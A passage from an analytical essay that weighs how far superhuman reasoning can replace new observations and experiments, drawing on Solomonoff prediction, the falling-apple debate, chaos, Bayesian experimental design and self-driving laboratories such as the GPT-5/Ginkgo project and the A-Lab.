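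*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. An infinite sum of positive numbers can be finite only if the numbers shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the truth. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor "universally reliable" if it converges in this way whatever computable process produces the data.

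The bound limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not how many observations come before them. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound allows hundreds of thousands of mistakes over the whole sequence, but once the predictor has seen the image, it makes hardly any more. If the sequence later switches to something quite different, having seen the image helps little, and the predictor starts making mistakes again. By the same reasoning, an ideal predictor could forecast a webcam's pictures of falling apples almost perfectly for years and still not know what makes the apples fall.

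Nobody can build the ideal predictor, because no computer can calculate *M*(*x*). Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approach *M*(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close it is. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no predictor a computer can run is reliable on every computable sequence. For any such predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is then wrong at every step, although the program is hardly more complicated than the predictor.

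Solomonoff still thought his method could serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which a computer could play by searching every line to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, but in 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching a small part of it. Yudkowsky is right that the ceiling is far above anything people do, but his argument has a gap, because the theorems don't establish how close a physical machine could come to it.

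### The cost of drawing a conclusion

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes the most that anyone could infer from some data from what a computer could infer in a reasonable time. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through two hundred cities, but trying all the routes would take longer than the universe has existed. With cleverer methods, however, mathematicians have found the provably shortest route through a particular set of 85,900 points without any further observations. This is the kind of gain Yudkowsky has in mind.

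Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can get from data. Classical information theory assumes unlimited computing power. By its measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing in mastering chess, because the game's short rules already determined everything it found. Finzi and colleagues therefore divide what a limited learner finds in data into a part it cannot predict, which looks like noise, and structure it can learn. They call the amount of learnable structure "epiplexity". A rough way to estimate it is to train a neural network on the data and add up, over the course of training, how far its error is above its final level.

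By this measure, computation can create information for a limited learner. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules. A learner with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with less does better to learn about the moving shapes the rules produce, although nobody wrote those shapes into the rules. This is good support for the idea that observers can get much more from what they already have. But knowledge gained this way concerns the consequences of rules and data the learner already has, so no amount of it would reveal the sex of a stranger's child.

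Finzi and colleagues also identify data that a limited learner cannot use. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number into a long string of digits. Anyone who knows the secret can reproduce the string, but researchers believe that without the secret, no practical computation can tell the string from noise. Good encryption works similarly, so an encrypted photograph can be useless even to a very clever reader who lacks the key. Finzi and colleagues add that even data with much learnable structure may not help with a particular task.

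*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also objects that a superintelligence with no knowledge is a contradiction. Intelligent systems work quickly because they reuse what they have already learned, just as a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer needs to multiply by repeated addition. A system could instead start with good assumptions built in, but evolution, an engineer or earlier training has to supply them. This is a fair criticism of the webcam example, but it matters less for AI systems that have already learned physics from text.

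### Three frames of a falling apple

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal took the webcam claim to mean that three frames of an apple would make Newton's theory very probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable.

titotal accepts that the first few frames would be worth a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge. Some markings also disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. From this an AI could guess that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the apple's speed is changing. But the returns soon diminish, because each frame closely resembles the ones before it. Frame 2,001 makes the estimate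 of the acceleration slightly more precise without adding anything about its cause. Better equipment does not necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room records nothing useful.

A second objection concerns variables that nobody has isolated. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, the attraction is

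$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1\times0.1}{0.5^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-12}\text{ newtons}.$$

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, much longer than an apple takes to fall from a tree, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. The acceleration in titotal's post is about ten times too small, apparently because it omits this step, so the apples there move only one atom's width instead of about a dozen. The error does not affect the conclusion, because if each pixel covers half a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is still less than a three-hundred-thousandth of a pixel.

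titotal estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times the attraction. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not remove the effect of the wind, because two apples can alter the flow of air between them in a way that pulls them slightly together. The physicist Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory. But he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind, and nobody makes such a measurement by accident.

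The third objection is that other theories predict the same frames. The camera might be in a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull equally on everything, or objects might simply accelerate downwards unless something stops them. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume an object out of view that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. It would also have no sign that gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull increases by less than one part in a million over a fall of two metres.

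General relativity is harder still to reach from a webcam, because its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. titotal mentions two observations that did separate the theories. One was the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. The other was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not fully explain. The unexplained part amounts to about 43 arcseconds a century. (titotal gives 38, an early estimate.)

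The Mercury example partly supports Yudkowsky. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit since 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915. For more than fifty years, anyone with the right theory could have tested it on existing records, so the explanation was delayed by a lack of reasoning. But those records had taken generations of careful work with telescopes to produce.

titotal ends with a trick. Both of the pictures in the post are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced either of them from these pictures would have been wrong about where the pictures came from. Several readers objected that a program for drawing realistic apples is more complicated than the laws of physics, so a reasoner who favours simple explanations should still prefer a real apple. That may well be true of a detailed photograph,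 but it depends on how complicated the whole explanation is, including the parts that have nothing to do with gravity.

One reader suggested that the light on the apple would be more useful than its fall, because reflections and shadows might lead to the equations of electromagnetism, and those equations to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam records only three totals for each point, through red, green and blue filters, and that nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from three numbers. Another reader agreed that a spectrograph would make the problem much easier. It seems to me that the difficulty is the lack of such an instrument.

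### Which theory is simpler?

In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied to titotal that an observation is no evidence for Newton's theory over general relativity, or the reverse, if both predict it. If an AI had somehow found that attraction follows Newton's formula very closely, it would have learned nothing about which theory is true, because general relativity predicts almost the same thing. Its preference would depend entirely on its prior. titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default unless evidence favored general relativity, but Byrnes thought general relativity might be the simpler of the two, or about equally simple.

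titotal found this hard to believe, since Newton's formula has fewer symbols and takes fewer lines of code to simulate. Byrnes replied that a theory can be simple to state and hard to calculate with. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12Rg_{\mu\nu}+\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}.$$

The symbols stand for complicated objects, but Byrnes suspected that titotal was counting the description of curved space as added complexity while leaving out the description of flat space. titotal then granted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but not for an AI with three frames. Byrnes agreed that the theory is much more natural for someone who already has evidence for special relativity, and said he was deliberately not defending the claim about three frames.

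Solomonoff's theory does not settle this dispute, because the length of the shortest program for a theory depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters after billions of observations. But that amount can easily be larger than the difference in length between two short theories, so after three frames it could determine which theory is preferred. In a language with curved geometry built in, Einstein's theory might well be shorter.

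A program that predicts a webcam's pictures also needs more than laws of gravity. Another commenter pointed out that it has to specify that there is a camera, that the camera is on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. The laws may be short; a commenter reports that Yudkowsky puts them at about 500 bits. The rest is probably far longer. The commenter therefore expected an ideal reasoner to prefer somewhat more complicated laws if they made the link between the laws and the pictures simpler. Someone else guessed that the whole description might fit into a few megabytes, and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find it. Nobody in the discussion calculated either figure. Three uncompressed high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits, but most of those bits are redundant, so the raw count doesn't show whether three frames would be enough.

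Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish considering a theory from having grounds to believe it. Mathematicians invent geometries without data, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it. One commenter recalled that Leibniz, also without new data, criticised Newton's idea of absolute space on grounds that sound rather like Einstein's. Even titotal's spaceship is close to the thought experiment Einstein started from, in which a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that could examine a million theories at once could easily be considering general relativity by the third frame.

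Yudkowsky's sentence may therefore be true, since he qualifies it with "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". But it would mean little in practice, because an agent can't build anything on a theory that is just one of a million it is considering. titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them. To act on a theory, an agent needs reasons to prefer it to its rivals, and three frames of an apple provide hardly any.

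### Theories that agree on every observation

Statisticians would describe the spaceship and the planet as a problem of identifiability. A theory is identifiable from a certain kind of observation if no rival gives the same probabilities to everything that the observer might see. Bayes' rule shows what happens otherwise. For two theories *A* and *B* and any data *D*,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

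If both theories give the data the same probability, the first fraction on the right equals one, and the data don't change the learner's relative confidence in *A* and *B*. More data of the same kind won't change it either, nor will more thought about the data. The learner may still be confident in one theory, because its shortest program might be ten bits shorter than the other's, which makes it about a thousand times as probable under Solomonoff's prior. But that confidence comes from a preference for simplicity and would be just as strong if the simpler theory were false.

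*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can deduce the sex of the third from this statement, but a family photograph would show it immediately.

Like the coffee-pot robot's limit, this one is often easy to escape by making a different observation. An agent that suspects it is in a spaceship can look out of a window, or measure whether things weigh slightly less at the top of a tall tower. Reasoning can identify a measurement for which the theories predict different results, but somebody still has to make it. The limit is also less common in practice than the webcam example suggests, because real agents usually have more than one kind of observation. Two theories that make the same predictions about apples may make different ones about tides.

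### Why better measurements do not extend forecasts far

An agent may know the right theory and still be unable to use it for prediction. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked through an example in AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*. It considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, at least a distance *L* of 5 centimetres apart. Two balls that approach a disk slightly apart hit its curved surface at slightly different angles, so they leave in different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least

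$$\frac{2L}{R}=\frac{2\times5}{2}=5.$$

After *N* bounces, the gap has grown by a factor of 5 to the power of *N*. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it completely.

If an agent can tolerate an error of Δ and knows the ball's starting position to within *δ*, the number of bounces it can forecast is at most about

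$$N\approx\frac{\log(\Delta/\delta)}{\log 5}.$$

The forecast therefore lengthens only with the logarithm of the precision. For a tolerable error of 2 centimetres, the formula gives:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Beyond that precision, quantum mechanics limits how far ahead we can predict, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. Faster calculation would not help, because calculating the path is a simple geometry problem. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes more generally that some important facts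 about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence.

Chaos limits one kind of knowledge, but we can infer little from it about how far an AI could surpass people. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made this distinction, and thought an AI could surpass humans by a wide margin even though nobody can know everything. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would apply equally to humans, who can plan. To use chaos as an argument against superintelligence, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the discoverable regularities. An agent can also learn the statistics of a chaotic system without being able to predict its exact path, as climate scientists do when they forecast averages decades ahead, far beyond the range of weather forecasts.

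An agent can often avoid needing a forecast. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time where its path is chaotic. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* made the general point that more control over outcomes means less need for accurate long-range forecasts. Some control needs no further observation, as when a fast vibration holds a double pendulum upright. But a pinball player still has to see where the ball is before every shot.

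## The case that better thinking speeds up experiments

Even a perfectly efficient reasoner would eventually learn all it could from its old observations and need new ones. Some people expect the wait for new observations to shrink as machines become more intelligent, because a better thinker can get by with fewer experiments and invent quicker ones.

### Scarce scientists and slow experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that better thinking could make experiments faster. Laboratories want more good scientists than they can find or afford, so a shortage of thinking already holds research back. If experiments were also running as fast as physically possible, science would have reached two unrelated limits at the same time, which they find implausible. They expect that if the number of scientists doubled, some of the new ones would invent faster ways to experiment. They add that companies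 complain about the cost of research staff, not about how slowly physical processes run.

The argument confuses a physical limit with scarcity. A physical limit is the shortest time in which any method could do the experiment. An input is scarce if more of it would help, and a laboratory that spends its money sensibly will find thinking and experiments scarce at the same time. Suppose that another $100,000 spent on chemists would bring a laboratory four more results a year, while the same sum spent on instruments would bring two. The director should then move money from instruments to chemists. As the chemists start to queue for the instruments, an extra chemist adds less and an extra instrument adds more, until another $100,000 spent on either would bring about three results. Sensible spending has then left the laboratory equally short of both. So when a company complains about the price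 of chemists, we can't infer that its experiments are fast enough.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, name hands-on laboratory work and intelligence as the two central bottlenecks in research. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley called the A-Lab, complains about slow experiments in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* He says that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question. Managers have little reason to complain about delays they think nobody can change.

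Nobody has shown that today's experiments run as fast as physics allows. Laboratories can use only the techniques that somebody has already invented, and faster ones may exist. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a clever experimenter might learn what a slowly growing silicon crystal would reveal from much smaller and faster experiments. They admit that some crucial experiments may be impossible to speed up, and their argument doesn't show how far away the physical limits are. They still conclude that those limits are very unlikely to prevent the thousandfold increase in intelligence that they defend. But if experiments could become only ten times faster, minds thinking a thousand times faster would still spend most of their time waiting for results.

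### Six ways to save an experiment

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are more specific about how thinking could replace waiting. They discuss it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster might not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect the need for experiments to be a much weaker constraint than it seems, because a clever reasoner can often do one of the following:

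1. find the answer in existing observations
2. find a test that is just as reliable but quicker
3. run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel
4. carry out several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards
5. build apparatus that experiments faster
6. prepare for each of the likely answers and skip the test

Researchers already use the second method. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), a team tried to make 34 materials that computers had predicted. They used arc melting, which is cheap and much faster than the usual method of grinding and firing powders repeatedly, but it limited them to materials suitable for arc melting. Researchers who choose a quicker test often have to study a slightly different or narrower question.

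Many unreliable tests can replace a reliable one only if their errors are independent. Averaging a thousand readings from a thermometer that is off by two degrees gives a precise answer that is still off by two degrees. The sixth method becomes harder to use as the number of open questions grows. An engineer who is unsure about one yes-or-no question can build two versions of a device, but covering every combination of answers to ten such questions would take 1,024 versions. A single device that works in every case would avoid this, but it may not be possible to design one.

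As an example of faster apparatus, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering one bacterium with the genes to make a series of drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately. They also imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio from a fast-thinking AI. The time saved is hard to estimate, because somebody would have to develop the bacterium first, and living cells would still need time to make the drugs.

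Their comparison of software with space probes is more convincing. Programmers run their programs constantly and fix whatever breaks, because a test costs almost nothing. Engineers who build space probes can't do this, so they think much harder before the launch and fit general-purpose instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet. People evidently run fewer experiments when experiments are expensive, so the number scientists run today is a poor guide to the number a very good thinker would need. The comparison gives less support to the idea that better thinking saves calendar time, because good planning reduces the number of probes but each one still has to travel to its destination.

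### The eclipse of 1919

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as a case study of the first method. They say that scientists took eight years to test the theory on new data, but that the wait did not delay any real progress because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. In their view, scientists discount data older than a theory only to guard against hindsight and cheating, and a good reasoner would not need this safeguard.

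According to *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (Kennefick, 2009), Einstein predicted in 1911 that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would shift by 0.87 arcseconds. He realised only in 1916, after finishing general relativity, that the curvature of space would double the shift to about 1.75 arcseconds. The eight-year figure therefore counts from an earlier idea that made a different prediction, and the eclipse test came little more than three years after the theory was finished.

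Astronomers had tried to measure the shift at earlier eclipses, but bad weather and the First World War prevented them. Kennefick thinks this was perhaps fortunate, since a good measurement before 1916 would have contradicted what Einstein was then predicting. Einstein corrected the prediction in the meantime by reasoning alone. This example supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than the one they chose.

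Whether the wait slowed progress depends on whose beliefs count. Frank Dyson, the astronomer who organised the expeditions, was moderately sceptical of the theory, as were most of his colleagues. One of them wrote in 1918 that only agreement with observations would make him accept it, and that the mathematics was "too beastly for words". Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these astronomers reasoned badly. Bayes' rule does give an old observation the same weight as a new one, as long as nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. But the drift in Mercury's orbit is only one number. Testing a second prediction, about a quite different phenomenon, could have favoured a rival theory, so even an ideal reasoner who was not yet certain would have wanted to see the result.

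The measurement itself took time that no amount of thought would have removed. Astronomers had to compare photographs of the stars around the eclipsed Sun with night photographs of the same stars. The team in Sobral, Brazil, waited two months for the Sun to move far enough away. Arthur Eddington, who observed from the island of Principe, would have had to wait almost half a year. Instead, he used comparison photographs from England and checked for any change in magnification by photographing other stars in both places. This saved months, but he had to assume that the magnification was the same during the eclipse as at night.

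The same expedition also collected information that people could not fully use at the time. The main telescope in Sobral lost focus during the eclipse, and its blurred photographs gave a shift of 0.93 arcseconds, close to the value that Dyson and Eddington labelled "Newtonian". A smaller telescope beside it gave 1.98. Dyson's team distrusted the main telescope and largely disregarded its result, though they noted that it rose to about 1.5 if the lens had lost focus without changing its magnification. In 1979 astronomers remeasured the photographs with a modern machine, analysed them with software, and got 1.55 for the main telescope, with an uncertainty of 0.34.

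Some historians and philosophers have suspected that bias towards Einstein influenced the decision to discard the first result. Suárez (2025), in *Daniel Kennefick's No Shadow of a Doubt*, a review of Kennefick's later book on the eclipse, finds Kennefick's defence of the astronomers convincing. Either way, for sixty years the photographs had contained better evidence than anyone had extracted from them.

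Yudkowsky and Soares also mention faster tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day for a civilisation that already had space flight. A civilisation without space flight would first have to build a satellite, which takes much longer.

### The Human Genome Project

The other historical example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, people expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the work happened in the final two years, with better methods and equipment.

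If at least half of the DNA was sequenced in the last two of the project's thirteen years, the average pace in those years was at least five and a half times that of the previous eleven. The early pace was therefore far below any physical limit, as Loosemore and Goertzel would expect. However, the project took only 13% less time than planned. Its planners may have counted on some improvement from the start, in which case the two years saved reflect only the improvement beyond what they expected.

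These figures also don't show how much of the gain came from better ideas and how much from buying more machines. Reading DNA is unusually easy to speed up with more machines because researchers can cut it into pieces and read many of them at once, whereas they can't split a five-year drug trial into shorter parts and run them at the same time.

### How to choose an informative experiment

Statisticians have a precise way to describe what a good experimenter does. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces it to Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that if the aim is knowledge, the best experiment is the one with the highest expected information. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines this expected information gain as

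$$\text{EIG}(\xi)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta\mid y,\xi)\big].$$

Here *θ* is the unknown quantity, *ξ* is a possible experiment, *y* is its result, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. For each experiment, the experimenter uses the prior to simulate the possible results, works out how much uncertainty each result would leave, and takes the average. This requires only thinking or computing, because it happens before anyone runs an experiment.

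The same quantity equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter knew *θ*. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict because the experimenter does not know *θ*. A coin flip is also hard to predict, but only because of chance, so it provides no information about anything else.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 equally likely molecules kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a day. Testing a single molecule provides only about a hundredth of a bit of information, so testing them one at a time could take up to 1,023 days.

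But the experimenter can also test mixtures. She numbers the molecules from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in ten binary digits, then prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every molecule whose first digit is 1, the second every molecule whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture contains 512 molecules, so its result is equally likely to be yes or no and provides one full bit. If the right molecule is number 613, which is 1001100101 in binary, mixtures 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 kill the bacterium and the others do not, so she can read the number from the results. No method could always find the right molecule in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible patterns of answers.

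She can also test all ten mixtures on the same day, because she does not need to know one digit to ask about another. The saving in tests and the saving in days are separate:

| Method | Tests | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Single molecules, one after another | up to 1,023 | up to 1,023 |
| Single molecules, all at once | 1,023 | 1 |
| Halving the remaining molecules each day | 10 | 10 |
| Ten binary mixtures, all at once | 10 | 1 |

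With enough money, she could have cut the wait to one day by buying apparatus for 1,023 simultaneous tests. Better thinking let her get the same result with about a hundredth of the apparatus.

### When the clever design fails

This example is unusually favorable to the thinker. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, all ten answers are right in only 35% of cases, and a single error points to the wrong molecule. Testing each mixture five times and taking the majority answer raises the success rate to 92% but takes 50 tests. A cleverer scheme could use fewer, but a yes-or-no test with this error rate provides at most 0.53 bits, so no scheme can be almost always right with fewer than about 19 tests. This kind of noise requires more tests but not more days, since all 50 can run at once.

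Mixing may also be impossible. One effective molecule among 512 may be too diluted to kill anything, the molecules may react with one another, and nobody can give a patient 512 drugs at once. The design also depends on exactly one molecule working. If molecules 1 and 2 both work, the results indicate molecule 3. She would discover the mistake by testing molecule 3 alone, but that would take another day.

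Calendar time becomes a more serious problem when each test can't be designed until the last result is in. *PASOA* (2024) distinguishes a static design, which fixes the experiments in advance, from a sequential one, which chooses each experiment based on the results so far. Suppose an engineer has to choose ten parts for a new machine, each from ten versions, and can tell whether a part is right only once all the earlier parts are right. If building and testing a prototype takes a month, she can test all ten versions of one part each month and finish in ten months, with a hundred prototypes. To finish in one month, she would have to build all ten billion combinations at once.

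Better thinking can still help her, because every part she can choose correctly by calculation saves a month. But if she can't think of the possible versions of the next part until she sees how the last one behaves, she can't build them all in advance, whatever her budget. As with Kelly's rounds of experiments, the total wait depends on how many results she needs one after another.

### How much software saves in the laboratory

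In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much such software reduces the number of experiments needed. The median acceleration factor across the studies reviewed was 6, meaning that a reference method needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100.

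The median probably overstates the software's advantage over human scientists, because the software was usually compared with random sampling. Of the 33 factors listed in the review, 19 come from replaying old experimental data and seven from computer models. The other seven come from new physical experiments and have a higher median, 18, but none compares the software with a person. The only two factors that involve people's choices are both 1.3.

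Shields and colleagues had 50 expert chemists and an optimisation program look for the conditions that gave a chemical reaction its highest yield. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they already knew a lot of chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment the program had overtaken them on average, and within fifty it found the best conditions. None of the chemists found them.

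The most direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments comes from Gongora and colleagues, who searched for tough structures among designs with four variables. Their program found better structures than a grid search did, with 18 times fewer experiments. In later work, they first gave the program results from a physical simulation, which reduced the number of experiments it needed to a tenth. The simulation provided a better prior, leaving less uncertainty to resolve by experiment.

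Adesiji and colleagues also found that the advantage over random sampling is greatest after 10 to 20 experiments for each variable and then declines. A laboratory that is going to try nearly everything anyway gains little from choosing the order well. In their simulations, noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed for the most complicated problems.

An acceleration factor compares the number of experiments each method needs, rather than the time each takes. Suppose random sampling needs 60 experiments and the software needs 10, a factor of 6. If the laboratory can run all 60 random experiments at once but the software has to wait for each result, the random search will finish in a tenth of the time. In practice, laboratories compromise by running large batches and letting the software learn between them.

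### GPT-5 and the price of protein

Smith and colleagues used such batches when they connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, in a mixture of DNA, lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and many other ingredients. GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 different mixtures. Robots prepared and measured the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested nearly 30,000 mixtures on 480 plates.

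The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 also proposed several of the published method's useful ingredients before anyone showed it the preprint describing that method. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, a mistake in converting units left every mixture with only two kinds of sugar.

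It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. After the third round, the researchers switched to a different DNA design and improved the preparation of the lysate. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and the preprint. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can separate the effects of so many simultaneous changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

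Most of the saving per litre apparently did not come from GPT-5's choices. According to the published figures, the total cost per litre fell by about $390, and about $330 of this came from using less lysate and DNA, which accounted for over 90% of the cost of the earlier method. Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same, smaller amounts of both into every mixture, although GPT-5's recipes may have helped to keep the yield high despite this. The cost per gram also fell because the yield rose, and the better lysate may have contributed to that. Smith and colleagues compared their result with published figures for the earlier method, not with another way of choosing mixtures on the same equipment, so the project provides no acceleration factor for GPT-5.

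It also shows how quick tests can mislead. The published method yields about 2.4 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only about 0.25 in the plates' tiny wells, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture there. Of the six best new mixtures, the one that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. The error margins are wide, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the researchers could not rely on the wells alone and had to retest the most promising mixtures in larger containers.

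OpenAI writes that the cost of ingredients becomes the limiting factor once a laboratory's robots can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team needs for dozens. We should expect this if the laboratory's director spends each dollar where it helps most. When one input becomes cheap, she buys more of it until something else limits her.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

Ceder's A-Lab became famous for its speed in November 2023, when *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) described its first long run. According to Chemistry World's 2024 summary of the original claims, the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

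The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials. They found that two thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of known ones. The predictions gave each element fixed positions in the crystal, but in the known compounds different elements share the same positions at random. Palgrave also called the software's X-ray analysis "very beginner". Ceder replied that a human could certainly do the analysis better, but that his team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

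In a 2026 correction, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, and reanalysed the X-ray measurements of the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds out of 57 attempts.

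Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. Most of the trouble came from poor inference, because people could reach better conclusions from the same X-ray measurements and could have found many of the supposedly new compounds in the existing literature. A laboratory that reasoned better would have avoided much of the dispute without running more experiments. But X-ray measurements alone cannot settle what the four inconclusive compounds are, however well they are interpreted. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that future projects check their products with a second, independent kind of measurement.

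Other laboratories have had similar difficulties. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* cites a project by Prein and colleagues that made 7 of 16 target compounds, six of which other chemists had apparently reported before. The paper also warns that a compound missing from the main database of crystal structures may still appear somewhere in the literature.

### What still took calendar time

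The reactions in the GPT-5 project usually had to stand at 30°C for 20 hours. If all the plates in each round had run together, the six rounds would have required five days of waiting in a six-month project. The rest of the time went to work such as preparing and ordering ingredients, finding out why identical mixtures gave different results, improving the lysate and repeating tests in tubes. Better planning and more equipment could shorten much of this work. For this project, at least, Loosemore and Goertzel are right that experiments could go much faster before reaching a physical limit. Getting below five days would be harder because GPT-5 needed each round's results to design the next, although better predictions might have made some rounds unnecessary.

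The A-Lab now completes its experimental cycle about a hundred times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. But its powders still have to bake, and when a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop until a graduate student answers the alert. These interruptions seem to affect only a small share of the samples. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes a later series of 1,035 A-Lab samples, in which the robots failed to recover 26 as powder and the researchers excluded nine more because of poor X-ray analysis. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports a larger share of losses. Software and experts had carefully selected the compounds, but 8 of 24 samples stuck so firmly to their containers that nobody could analyse them.

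Ceder's team is installing a furnace that will record a reaction as it happens, instead of only what went in and what came out. Each bake would take just as long but should provide more information, so the software may need fewer bakes.

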